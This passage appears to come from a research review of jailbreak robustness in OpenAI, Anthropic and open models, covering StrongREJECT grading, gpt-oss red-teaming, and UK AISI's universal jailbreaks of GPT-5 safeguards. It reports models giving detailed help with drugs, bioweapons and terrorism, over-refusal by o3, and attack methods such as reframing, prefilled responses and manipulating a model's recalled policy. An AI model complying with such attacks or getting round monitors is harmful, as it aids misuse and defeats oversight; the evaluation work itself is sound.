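Yet ten errors are less than 1% of about 1,200 responses and would lower a plain average by only 0.008. The metric is designed to select a model's worst answers, so it also selects answers the grader wrongly marked as bad.

A grader that is accurate on average, as the original StrongREJECT grader was, can still distort a comparison if it grades one model's style of refusal less accurately than another's. Here the errors favoured blunt refusals over helpful redirection, which favoured o3 over Claude.

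OpenAI's correction is credible because it improved a competitor's result. But OpenAI didn't publish corrected scores or say how many errors it had found. It wrote that the errors explained most of the gap, so a small real difference may remain. If the researchers read only the responses marked as failures, they would also have missed harmful answers that the autograder had passed as safe, which would have made every model look safer than it was. heise's caption for OpenAI's chart left out the correction and said that o3 and o4-mini offered the best protection against jailbreaks.

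### The failures that remained

Most of Claude's real failures came from a simple reframing that presents a harmful request as an innocent question on the same subject. o3 resisted this much better and failed mostly on encoded text, translations into rare languages and combinations of techniques. Reframing worked far more consistently on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were also vulnerable to lightly disguised requests. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 sometimes withstood attacks in rare languages only because they didn't understand the language well enough to answer, a protection that would disappear as they improved.

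Even after the manual review, whether some answers counted as failures depended on one's view of what a model should refuse. In OpenAI's example of a failure by both Claude models, the models described racist laws and propaganda in history in general terms and commented on why people should understand them. Many teachers would find this answer acceptable. In a similar example, o4-mini gave detailed advice on deceiving a health inspector, which would help a dishonest restaurant owner. OpenAI had selected the questions according to its own policies, and Anthropic may have intended its models to answer some of them.

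Both Claude models also failed on a few questions without a jailbreak. OpenAI attributed these failures to small gaps in what the models had learned to refuse. Such failures lower a StrongREJECT score just as successful jailbreaks do, although they don't measure resistance to jailbreaks.

### The tutor test and other conflicts of instructions

The tutor test separated reasoning from non-reasoning models less clearly. OpenAI reported that o3 and o4-mini did very well and that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse. But Sonnet 4 without thinking also did extremely well, and beat Opus 4 with thinking by a wide margin.

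Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 are different models, so that comparison can't show what thinking contributed. But OpenAI also wrote that in one jailbreak scenario the Claude models did better with reasoning off than with it on. This is the opposite of Anthropic's StrongREJECT result. It is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own experiments on reasoning effort, where more reasoning helped most when the prompt contained a clear rule, as the tutor's prompt did.

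The attacks may explain the difference. Many StrongREJECT techniques disguise a request, and a reasoning model can see through the disguise. In the tutor test, the user argues for an exception in ordinary language. All the models resisted far-fetched stories, but calm, believable claims about the user's role or authority were much more effective, and one of these defeated every model but one. A model that thinks about such a claim may find it reasonable. OpenAI didn't test this explanation, but the two best models failed on different arguments. o3 was more likely to accept an appeal to outside authority or to someone's welfare. Sonnet 4 withstood those appeals but was more likely to believe that the tutor's rules had changed during the conversation.

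OpenAI gave the models the rule only in a system message, because Claude has no separate type of message for operators. This probably put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. When OpenAI added the operator's message, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75. It is harder to explain why o4-mini was described as performing "very well", since in April it had scored only 0.69 with the rule in the system message. Either the model or the test had changed, or the description was generous.

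In other tests of whether a model obeys its instructions, Claude was at least as good as o3. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored perfectly at keeping a password from the user. On a harder version of the test, the Claude models matched or slightly exceeded o3 and o4-mini. The chains of thought showed that a model can recognise an attack and still fail to resist it. In one case, Opus 4 identified the trick, decided not to reveal the password, and then revealed it while explaining its decision.

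The Claude models also did slightly better than o3 when a user tried over several messages to make the model break a rule in its system message. This result probably overstates their advantage, because red-teamers had found the prompts by attacking specific OpenAI models, and OpenAI replayed them unchanged on Claude. As with the attacks written for o3-mini, this biases the comparison against the models the attackers had worked on. OpenAI acknowledged this and said the comparison was not strictly like for like.

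The scoring caused problems here too. In one conversation, the system message required the model to speak only in poems, and the user described a life-threatening allergic reaction. Every model dropped the poetry and gave plain medical advice, which counted as a failure.

### Anthropic's tests of help with misuse

Anthropic published its half of the exercise, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, on its *Alignment Science Blog*. According to an unofficial summary of the report, Anthropic had agents built on Claude play users and hold thousands of long conversations with the models. In a related test, an investigating agent examined each model 50 times, in conversations of about 100 turns. The agents could react to what a model said instead of working from a fixed list of jailbreaks, so these tests were closer to adaptive attacks than StrongREJECT was. Some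 of the models cooperated readily, so the agents did not need elaborate jailbreaks.

GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped simulated users with serious crimes much more readily than o3 or the Claude models did. The three models gave detailed help with making drugs, developing biological weapons and planning terrorist attacks, often after little more than a direct request. Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3. Opus 4 resisted better than the three models but sometimes complied.

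The Guardian's *ChatGPT offered bomb recipes and hacking tips during safety tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 "more permissive than we would expect". Repeating a harmful request or giving a flimsy pretext, such as a claim to be doing research, was enough to make them comply. Anthropic added that safeguards outside the model might block many of these methods in practice. It was studying the models' tendencies, so its findings do not estimate how often real users would succeed.

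o3's caution had a cost. It refused inappropriately in about 4% of extreme scenarios, the highest rate of any model, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. Part of its resistance to misuse may therefore have come from a greater readiness to refuse in general. Sonnet 4 was similarly resistant without refusing so much, which suggests that the trade-off is not inevitable.

### Why o4-mini complicates the picture

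o4-mini is a reasoning model, and OpenAI trained it with deliberative alignment. It scored almost the same as o3 on both jailbreak tests in the system card, and it was again among the most robust models when OpenAI ran StrongREJECT for the joint exercise. In Anthropic's conversations it behaved more like GPT-4o. Reasoning before answering, even with deliberative alignment, was evidently not enough to make a model resist persistent misuse, and a high StrongREJECT score did not predict that it would.

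Most of Anthropic's tests used a text-based set-up that did not follow OpenAI's recommended practice for its interface, and Anthropic acknowledged that this could disadvantage OpenAI's reasoning models. But o3 presumably faced the same disadvantage and did well, so the set-up is unlikely to explain why o4-mini did worse than o3.

A better explanation may be that o4-mini was worse at deciding whose instructions to follow. The permissive models often complied with little resistance when the system prompt encouraged it. In OpenAI's April tests, when an operator's message conflicted with a higher-ranking system message, o3 followed the system message 86% of the time and o4-mini 68%. A model that defers too much to operators will be easier to misuse under a permissive prompt. StrongREJECT would not detect this weakness because its attacks come from the user. o3-mini's poor results in the agent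 contest earlier that year had raised a similar concern about small reasoning models.

Some accounts of the exercise overlooked that o4-mini was an exception. VentureBeat reported that both companies had found reasoning models, including o4-mini, resistant to jailbreaks, though the same article also listed o4-mini among the models that helped with misuse. But Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) described o3 as the most robust model and grouped o4-mini with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's results externally validated its findings about reasoning models, but it named only o3 in support.

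### How much a rival's tests confirm

Anthropic's result for o3 is the best outside support OpenAI got from the exercise. Anthropic is a competitor with no obvious reason to exaggerate o3's robustness. It chose the test, used conversations that were not copied from OpenAI's benchmarks, and found that o3 did better than its own Opus 4. Its less favourable findings on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini call for more caution, because Claude models did much of the summarising and scoring and may have been biased towards answers that resembled their own. Such bias could change a close ranking, but it would not easily cause a refusal to be recorded as detailed help with a terrorist attack.

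OpenAI's StrongREJECT run, by contrast, adds little evidence that OpenAI's own models resist jailbreaks. The company had already used the benchmark to compare its reasoning models with GPT-4o, and it now repeated much the same test with its own choice of questions. If o3 had learned in training to resist the well-known jailbreaks in the test, it would have done well both times. The run is more useful as a check on Anthropic, whose claim that the Claude 4 models resist common jailbreaks held up when a competitor chose the questions and attacks and graded the answers.

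Together the tests support ranking o3 and the Claude 4 models above GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They don't show how much of that ranking is due to reasoning, because OpenAI had no version of o3 with reasoning switched off. The Claude models could be tested both ways, and the effect of reasoning depended on the test. It made a large difference on Anthropic's version of StrongREJECT, but on OpenAI's tutor test the models did better without it.

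## gpt-oss: an open reasoning model whose safety outsiders could retest

On 5 August 2025, three weeks before it published its joint tests with Anthropic, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two reasoning models that anyone can download. Outsiders can run them on their own computers without OpenAI's filters and read the whole chain of thought. Outside tests supported OpenAI's claim that the models resist common jailbreaks, but attacks that researchers designed specifically for these models succeeded most of the time.

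### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) confirms that it used deliberative alignment to teach both models to refuse forbidden requests, resist jailbreaks and prioritize system messages over operators' and users' messages. OpenAI tested the models with its own version of StrongREJECT, which inserts known jailbreaks into requests from the company's refusal tests. The scores are again the share of safe responses.

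| Subject of the request | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 0.979 | 0.960 | 0.980 |
| Violence | 0.983 | 0.979 | 0.991 |
| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 0.993 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| Sexual content | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.974 |

The larger model did about as well as o4-mini, and the smaller one did slightly worse. This result is less impressive than it looks, because o4-mini almost matched o3 on StrongREJECT but readily helped simulated criminals in Anthropic's tests. OpenAI also gave no jailbreak score for a model that doesn't reason.

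OpenAI did include GPT-4o in a test of refusals in long, difficult conversations that resemble real use. The unweighted average score across eleven subjects was 0.88 for gpt-oss-120b, 0.85 for gpt-oss-20b, 0.83 for o4-mini and 0.81 for GPT-4o. In these conversations, gpt-oss-120b responded unsafely to 31% of requests about non-violent crime, compared with 2% in the jailbreak test. The two tests used different requests and conversations, but OpenAI evidently had harder tests for the model than known jailbreaks.

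Both models did worse on instruction priority, which OpenAI measured with attempts by users to override rules set by the system or the operator.

| What the model had to do | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the system message secret | 0.832 | 0.881 | 0.993 |
| Resist a user's attempt to hijack it | 0.780 | 0.639 | 0.917 |
| Avoid a phrase banned by the system message | 0.912 | 0.793 | 0.937 |
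| Protect a password in the system message | 0.965 | 0.947 | 0.982 |
| Avoid a phrase banned by the operator | 0.909 | 0.661 | 0.912 |
| Protect a password in the operator's message | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.947 |

gpt-oss-20b scored below o4-mini on all six tests and gpt-oss-120b on five. OpenAI said that it didn't yet know why. It warned that developers might be less able to prevent jailbreaks of gpt-oss by putting rules in the system message. This weakness matters more in an open model, because whoever runs it has to supply any safeguards beyond the model's own training.

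Anyone with the weights can also retrain the model. OpenAI did this to see how dangerous gpt-oss-120b could become. It rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests and called the approach highly effective. Jailbreak tests of gpt-oss therefore provide little evidence about what attackers with the skill and computing power to retrain it could do.

### Huawei's comparison of 32 open models

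The broadest outside test came from Huawei. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 open models from thirteen families, with between 3 and 235 billion parameters, on about 22,000 harmful prompts from five public datasets. Almost 21,000 of these prompts came from SorryBench and StrongREJECT, which together supplied 56 jailbreak techniques. AdvBench, HarmBench and XSTest supplied plain harmful requests.

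The researchers also tried four attacks that imitate a model's reasoning. Two work through the user's message. The other two interfere with the model's own response, so the attacker needs control over how the model runs or a service that permits such interference. The researchers did not adapt any of the four to a particular model.

An autograder, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, judged each response nine times, and the researchers used the majority verdict. They counted a response as unsafe if either the answer or the chain of thought contained harmful content, which is stricter than judging the answer alone. They found that the grader sometimes flagged reasoning that merely discussed a harmful request before refusing it. In one such case, it rated a refusal by gpt-oss-20b safe only about 80% of the time. If its nine judgements were independent, voting would reduce the chance of a wrong verdict on that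 response from 20% to about 2%, but voting doesn't help on responses that the grader misjudges more than half the time.

Li and colleagues ranked the models by taking each one's highest attack success rate on each of the five datasets, with or without the four added attacks, and averaging the results. gpt-oss-20b had the lowest average, followed by Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and gpt-oss-120b. The gap between gpt-oss-20b and the weakest models was as much as 55 percentage points.

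With its reasoning suppressed, gpt-oss-120b gave almost no unsafe answers to the three sets of plain requests until the researchers interfered with its response. The stronger form of interference succeeded 9.5% to 35.2% of the time. With reasoning enabled, the same interference had a 0% success rate on AdvBench. On StrongREJECT, attacks that interfered with the response succeeded against both gpt-oss models just over 20 percentage points more often than attacks through the user's message.

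This is good evidence for OpenAI's claim about known jailbreaks. Huawei had no obvious reason to favor OpenAI, and its own openPangu model was less safe than Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which was more than a year older. But Li and colleagues didn't test attacks tailored to one model, attacks spread over several messages, or instruction priority, the weak point reported in OpenAI's card. They also reported no refusal rates for harmless requests, although XSTest includes 250 of them, so some of gpt-oss's lead could come from refusing more requests of every kind. Ri and colleagues had found that reasoning made gpt-oss-20b refuse more harmless prompts as well as more harmful ones.

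A US government evaluation by CAISI supports the same conclusion in less detail. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that four American models, including gpt-oss, complied with 5% to 12% of harmful requests under public jailbreaks, while three DeepSeek models complied with 95% to 100%. CAISI was not neutral. In the announcement from NIST, its parent agency, the US commerce secretary cited the report as evidence that "American AI dominates". Still, bias in the choice of tests is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

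### Reasoning and other differences in training

Li and colleagues concluded that their ranking demonstrates a significant advantage for reasoning, but the ranking can't show this by itself because the models come from different developers and differ in their safety training. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model that doesn't reason, was among the five safest. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on the reasoning of its R1 model was far less safe than Llama 3.1 70B, the conventional model that Li and colleagues compared it with. On AdvBench, attacks through the user's message succeeded 58.6% of the time against DeepSeek's model and 7.9% against Llama 3.1 70B. DeepSeek had started from a different version, Llama 3.3 70B, according to Pathmanathan and Huang, so its training may not explain the whole gap.

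Comparisons of reasoning and conventional models built from the same base gave mixed results. Alibaba's reasoning version of Qwen3-Next was safer overall than its conventional version, but Mistral's reasoning version of Ministral 3 was less safe overall than its conventional one.

The researchers also tested ten models with reasoning on and with it suppressed. Reasoning made both gpt-oss models, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B and GLM-4.5-Air safer against the 56 jailbreak techniques, but it made openPangu and several Qwen3 models less safe. For four of the ten models, the paper reports separate SorryBench attack success rates for the answer and for the whole response.

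| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning, answer only | With reasoning, answer or chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.8% | 11.5% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.0% | 13.3% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.5% | 9.3% | 15.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 14.9% | 9.1% | 12.3% |
| Average | 9.3% | 10.8% | 16.3% |

Reasoning raised the success rate by 7 percentage points on average, but by only 1.5 points when only the answers were counted. Most of the apparent harm from reasoning was therefore in the chain of thought, which a developer can hide. Qwen3-32B was an exception whose answers also became unsafe almost twice as often.

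The comparison is harder to interpret for gpt-oss because the models have low, medium and high reasoning settings but no way to turn reasoning off. Li and colleagues therefore chose low effort and changed the input format so that the model would go straight to its answer. In one published example, gpt-oss-20b still reasoned inside its answer. The models had also probably not been trained on this format, which could have made them less safe regardless of how much they reasoned.

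The study fits the view that reasoning helps when a developer has trained the model to use it for safety, as OpenAI did. It also suggests that the benefit has limits, since Seed-OSS became safer with reasoning but still belonged to one of the three most vulnerable families.

### The red-teaming challenge and the attacks that worked

On the day it released gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI invited the public to look for faults in the model through a $500,000 red-teaming challenge on the competition site Kaggle, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Turkmenportal reported that teams of up to five people had 21 days to make one submission, and that a panel from OpenAI and other leading laboratories would award $50,000 to each of ten winners. More than 600 teams entered, and MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) puts the number of participants at over 5,900.

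The challenge doesn't provide an attack success rate. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, noted that OpenAI was paying for "novel" vulnerabilities. Entrants had no reason to report how often their attacks failed, and a fault could win a prize even if it rarely occurred. Some of the work also wasn't about jailbreaks. Holistic AI, one of the ten winners, drew lessons about systems of agents built on top of a model.

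Nils Durner, who received an honourable mention, wrote in *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge* that gpt-oss's adherence to the order of priority among instructions was brittle, which is consistent with the weakness reported in the model card. In a later post, *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, he wrote that another team's way around the same safeguard also worked on o4-mini. Outsiders had thus used an open model to find a weakness in one whose weights OpenAI doesn't publish.

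*Bag of Tricks for Subverting Reasoning-Based Safety Guardrails* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) reported attack success rates above 90% against the gpt-oss models on five benchmarks. Part of the work had earned an honourable mention in the challenge.

### How both results can be correct

A success rate above 90% is consistent with OpenAI's scores of 0.96 and higher, because OpenAI's score is an average over many known jailbreaks, most of which fail, while an attacker needs only one that works. Suppose a test uses 36 techniques, as StrongREJECT did in the Huawei study, and one always succeeds while the other 35 always fail. Anyone who knew the right technique would succeed every time, but the average success rate would be 1/36, or 2.8%. The model would score 0.972, which is almost exactly gpt-oss-20b's average in OpenAI's jailbreak test.

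OpenAI didn't publish results for each technique, so the card doesn't show whether gpt-oss-20b's failures were concentrated in a few of them. The Huawei study shows that this can happen. Gemma 3 27B ranked among the five safest models overall, but one role-play jailbreak that has been public for years succeeded against it every time.

Attacks designed for one model widen the gap further, because no fixed list contains them. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues from the University of Chicago's XLab spent about 15 hours trying to break gpt-oss-20b and judged it exceptionally robust to jailbreaks by people who can only send it messages. They then designed an attack around its style of reasoning and achieved a success rate of about 85%.

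That figure allowed several tries at each request. The test set contained eight rewordings of every request, and if the team used all eight and they were independent, a success rate of 21% per try would be enough:

1 − (1 − 0.21)^8 ≈ 0.85

The real tries were probably not independent, but the model was sensitive to small changes. In one case it recognised a request as a form of computer attack and refused, then complied with a slightly reworded version.

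Roe and colleagues counted any non-trivial harmful information as a success, even if the model presented it as educational. They said that requiring detailed information without caveats would have given a much lower success rate. However, their manual checks suggested that the autograder had missed some successes.

The chains of thought suggest how deliberative alignment fails. In one set of tests, the model mentioned its policy in about 75% of refusals but only 30% of the cases where it complied. Sometimes it invented a policy that permitted the request and followed that. The link between refusing and reasoning about policy supports OpenAI's account of how the method works, but the invented policies show that the model's memory of the policy could be manipulated.

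Roe and colleagues thought a commercial service could easily block their particular attack with a filter. OpenAI could add one to ChatGPT, but not to copies of gpt-oss that other people run.

### Training other models with deliberative alignment

Outsiders have also tested the method by applying it to models that had not received it. Pathmanathan and Huang trained six small models on the reasoning of seven stronger ones, starting with about 41,000 labelled prompts. They published scores from before the training for five of the six. Two of their benchmarks, DAN and WildJailbreak, consist largely of jailbreaks. Each range in the table runs from the best to the worst result across the seven sources of reasoning, measured before the optional final stage of reinforcement learning.

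| Trained model | DAN, before | DAN, after | WildJailbreak, before | WildJailbreak, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 43.1% | 13.3–31.6% | 48.1% | 11.6–37.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 41.9% | 21.6–56.7% | 51.1% | 18.8–67.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21.0% | 18.5–37.4% | 18.7% | 11.0–47.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 40.5% | 18.8–35.2% | 24.8% | 20.0–35.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 40.0% | 13.0–45.1% | 35.4% | 9.8–54.2% |

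The attack success rate fell in most cases, often by half or more, but it never came close to zero. It rose in 8 of 35 combinations on DAN and in 13 of 35 on WildJailbreak. Llama 3.2 1B, which started as the safest model on both benchmarks, usually became less safe. A stronger source of reasoning did not reliably produce a safer model.

Reinforcement learning didn't reliably remove the remaining vulnerability. Pathmanathan and Huang applied it to twelve of the combinations, and the attack success rate on WildJailbreak rose in seven of them. For Llama 3.2 1B trained on the reasoning of an 8-billion-parameter model, the rate rose from 11.0% to 34.1%.

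Some of the improvement may also reflect lost ability, because a model that has become worse at answering questions may give fewer harmful answers too. Training on the smallest source model's reasoning roughly halved the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's scores in mathematics and general knowledge.

The study also includes an adaptive test, in which an automated attacker revised its jailbreaks over eight rounds. The test compared two of the trained models with the same models before training.

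| Model | Success rate before training | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 88% | 68% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68% | 18% |

The large fall for Qwen was unexpected from the static tests, where the same source of reasoning had raised its attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 24.8% to 28.6%. The Llama result may overstate the method's benefit, because the researchers used the only one of the seven sources that had made Llama safer on all their static benchmarks.

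These scores come from the untrained models, so they are a proper baseline for the whole procedure but a weaker control for the reasoning in it. The trained models had seen thousands of extra safety examples, and training on ordinary refusals might also have helped. The researchers could have isolated the effect of the reasoning by training another copy of each model on the same prompts and answers without the chains of thought. Another problem with the static results is that Llama Guard 3 both filtered the training examples and judged the results. The models may have learned to produce answers that Llama Guard 3 accepts but a different grader would not.

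The remaining unsafe answers often contained fluent reasoning about safety. In one published example, a trained model considered a request to make a fictional virus deadlier, checked it mainly against the rules on hate and harassment, found no violation and decided to comply. Like gpt-oss-20b when it invented a policy, the model reasoned about the request but applied the wrong rule.

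## GPT-5 and later models under expert testing by the UK AI Security Institute

The outside attacks on gpt-oss targeted models with no filter around them. GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later, on 7 August 2025, combined trained refusals with monitors that watch for dangerous biology. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports near-perfect scores against known jailbreaks. It also summarises attacks by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whose experts overcame the trained refusals several times and got past every layer of protection once.

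### OpenAI's scores for GPT-5

GPT-5 consists of a fast model that answers directly (gpt-5-main), a reasoning model (gpt-5-thinking), and a router that chooses between them. OpenAI tested both models and their predecessors on its own version of StrongREJECT, where the score is the share of safe responses.

| Subject of the request | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | gpt-5-main | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
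| Non-violent crime | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.934 | 0.937 |
| Violence | 0.999 | 0.992 | 0.948 | 0.955 |
| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.978 | 0.981 |
| Sexual content | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.967 | 0.961 |

OpenAI described gpt-5-thinking as generally on par with o3, which had left little room for improvement. The gap between gpt-5-thinking and the non-reasoning gpt-5-main is much larger. Averaged over the four subjects, gpt-5-main responded unsafely 4.3% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 0.3%. OpenAI had given both models the same new kind of safety training, so comparing them is somewhat fairer than comparing o1 with GPT-4o, although they still differ in more than reasoning.

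OpenAI calls the new training "safe completions". The model learns to keep its answer within policy, for example by staying general, instead of guessing the user's intent and then complying or refusing. OpenAI designed this training partly for requests that have both harmful and harmless uses. Extra reasoning had not helped its earlier models with such requests.

The card also includes harder biology tests, run without the monitors. On prompts that red-teamers with relevant PhDs wrote to extract forbidden help, gpt-5-thinking responded safely 92.1% of the time and o3 82.9%. On difficult prompts resembling real traffic, the figures were 95.7% and 89.9%. gpt-5-thinking failed on about 8% of the experts' prompts, compared with 0.3% of known jailbreaks. OpenAI wrote that the failures show how often its other safeguards have to act.

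### What the outside experts found

More than 400 outside testers spent over 5,000 hours testing GPT-5. In one blind comparison, 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and policing tried to plan violent attacks with gpt-5-thinking and o3 in parallel. They rated gpt-5-thinking safer 65.1% of the time, partly because it gave less detail. In OpenAI's similar comparison of o1 with an older model, o1's extra detail counted against it.

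Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, tested the model with more than 70 of its own experts and almost a million automated conversations. It found the model highly resistant to generic single-message jailbreaks. Attacks tailored to the model and spread over several messages occasionally succeeded, but took a lot of effort.

The most demanding tests concerned biological weapons, where GPT-5 had a second layer of defence. A fast classifier checked whether a conversation was about biology. If it was, a separate reasoning model judged whether the response broke OpenAI's policy and should be blocked. Four outside groups attacked GPT-5 in this area.

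| Testers | Effort | Against the model or some of the layers | Against all the layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 biologists under contract to OpenAI | About 380 hours over ten days | 46 reported jailbreaks, three of them with practically useful information | The monitor would have blocked those three |
| Participants on Gray Swan's platform | 28,367 attempts | 277 successful reports (0.98%) | The monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60 examples OpenAI reviewed, and the other two were grading errors |
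| FAR.AI | 80 hours over one week | One general-purpose jailbreak | One possible bypass, with much worse answers |
| AISI | Not stated | Several jailbreaks, with no loss of capability | One bypass |

AISI and FAR.AI may have reached different results because they had different access. FAR.AI worked through the API that OpenAI sells to developers. OpenAI gave AISI prototype versions of the safeguards, the design of the monitoring system, its content policy for biology and the monitors' chains of thought. An attacker who can read why a monitor blocked a response knows much better what to change. AISI's success therefore shows that a complete bypass existed, but not how long a criminal without this access would have taken to find one.

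In the results for the first two groups, "would have blocked" means that the monitor would have stopped a finished attack, whose creator may not have been trying to beat it. People who see their attacks blocked can revise them. The monitor also had known gaps, catching 83.8% of the responses it should have stopped in a deliberately difficult set of examples. OpenAI measured this for an earlier product, ChatGPT agent, and did not repeat the test for GPT-5.

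OpenAI had not finished repairing these weaknesses when it published the card. It wrote that the bypass AISI found "is being patched", so the card doesn't show that the fix came before release. OpenAI was also working on some of the weaknesses FAR.AI had found and planned to strengthen the system after release. Two outside groups had reported 47 findings on prompt injection, ten of them notable, and OpenAI made some of the necessary changes before launch.

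OpenAI also argued that developing AISI's bypass on a normal account would have triggered many warnings and eventually a ban. This is reasonable, because finding a jailbreak involves many failed attempts, but it applies less to someone who gets a finished jailbreak from another person.

### Why a high score and a successful jailbreak are compatible

OpenAI's StrongREJECT score is an average over known attacks, while AISI tests whether skilled people can find a single universal jailbreak, and how long they need. As with gpt-oss, a high average doesn't rule out a new attack that works, so GPT-5 could resist over 99% of known attacks and still fail AISI's test.

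Participants in Gray Swan's campaign succeeded in 0.98% of their attempts, and OpenAI sorted the 277 successes into six distinct jailbreaks. Despite the low success rate, any one of the six would be enough for an attacker if it also got past the monitor.

AISI's standard is stricter than StrongREJECT in requiring a jailbroken model to give forbidden information about as accurately as a similarly capable model with no safeguards. FAR.AI's possible bypass of GPT-5 would probably not have qualified, because it made the answers much worse. AISI also tests whether a jailbreak works repeatedly and doesn't count a single offensive reply, since building a weapon would take many exchanges with a model.

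### How long the institute's experts needed

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of work and more than 30 systems. AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested, so the time needed to find one became a more informative measure than whether one existed.

AISI's main comparison is between two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the older one and more than seven hours to break the newer one. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at AISI, Xander Davies (2025) repeated these figures and gave two more comparisons.

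| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, other harmful requests and biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Recent models from different developers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

Neither source names the models, so readers cannot tell whether GPT-5 is among them, whether the two systems released six months apart came from the same developer, or which models reason before answering. The times are therefore evidence that the best-protected systems became harder to break, but they are not a record of any one company's progress.

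Davies called time a "pretty rough metric", and the 40-fold difference between the two systems is rougher than it looks. Each time appears to come from a single search. Suppose that finding a jailbreak were pure luck, with the same chance of success in every minute, and that two models were equally robust. The longer search would still last at least *r* times as long as the shorter one with probability

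2 / (1 + *r*)

For *r* = 42, the ratio of seven hours to 10 minutes, this is about 5%. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, but the true ratio could be much smaller or larger than 40.

The expert broke the older system with an attack that was already public, so the 10 minutes do not include the time someone else spent inventing it. The newer system required a new attack, and this difference exaggerates the gap. On the other hand, Davies said his team's methods became more sophisticated whenever defences improved. If the expert who attacked the newer system had better methods, the gap understates how much harder that system was to break. When FAR.AI compared four models in 2026, it measured the cost of breaking them instead of the time.

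### Effort and investment, or better reasoning

Davies argued that the improvement came more from developers' effort and investment than from models getting smarter. He said that when he began this work, some people expected a sufficiently intelligent model to recognize attempts to misuse it, but he had not yet seen evidence that this was the main cause of greater robustness.

He supported this with a chart of models' scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, against their resistance to attacks. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). This is another form of the weak correlation from the 2025 agent contest, so it adds no new evidence and is just as uncertain. The contest also mostly tested whether models obeyed operators' rules, while the times AISI's experts needed to jailbreak models mostly concern biological misuse.

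The difference between types of request is better evidence. Davies's team needed about 30 times as long to jailbreak the same model for biological misuse as for other harmful requests. The model's intelligence and ability to reason before answering were the same in both cases, so neither explains the difference. Davies attributed it to protections that companies had built for a narrow set of requests. GPT-5's monitors, which covered only biology, are one example. According to SC Media, at least three groups of researchers claimed to have jailbroken GPT-5 after its release.

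OpenAI's figures also give some support to Davies. The smaller reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, was slightly safer than the full model on both sets of biology prompts in the GPT-5 card. It scored 93.6% against 92.1% on the experts' prompts, and 96.8% against 95.7% on the prompts resembling real traffic. If robustness came mainly from intelligence, one would expect the full model to score higher.

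But investment and reasoning can be combined, since deliberative alignment is a form of investment that works only on a model that reasons. AISI listed deliberative alignment, Anthropic's real-time classifiers and faster repair of universal jailbreaks among the measures that preceded the progress it had seen. A model's score on GPQA's science questions is weak evidence of whether its developer has trained it to reason about safety rules, so a weak correlation with GPQA is compatible with a substantial benefit from that training.

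There is also direct evidence that reasoning contributes to robustness. gpt-5-thinking resisted known jailbreaks much better than gpt-5-main, and Anthropic's Claude 4 models did better on StrongREJECT with thinking on. Reasoning may also account for some of the apparent success of filters, since the second stage of GPT-5's monitor is itself a reasoning model.

AISI's expert testers, however, overcame GPT-5's trained refusals several times without making the model less capable. In all but one case, the monitor then flagged the output. Reasoning probably makes known and generic attacks fail more often and gives experts some extra work. How much extra work is unknown, because AISI has not published times for the same model with reasoning on and off.

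### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

By 2026, the main concern in these tests had widened from biology to hacking. AISI tested the hacking ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its safeguards against malicious use. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious query OpenAI had supplied, and also when the model acted as an agent over several steps. The Decoder reported that the jailbreak had bypassed every safeguard.

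OpenAI strengthened the system-level safeguards for GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, by adding classifiers that detect patterns in the model's internal activity and extending its protection against universal jailbreaks found by automated attackers. Penligent, a security company that reviewed the system card, wrote that AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to launch. AISI developed some of them within hours, with extensive "grey-box" access, meaning information about the safeguards that ordinary users don't have.

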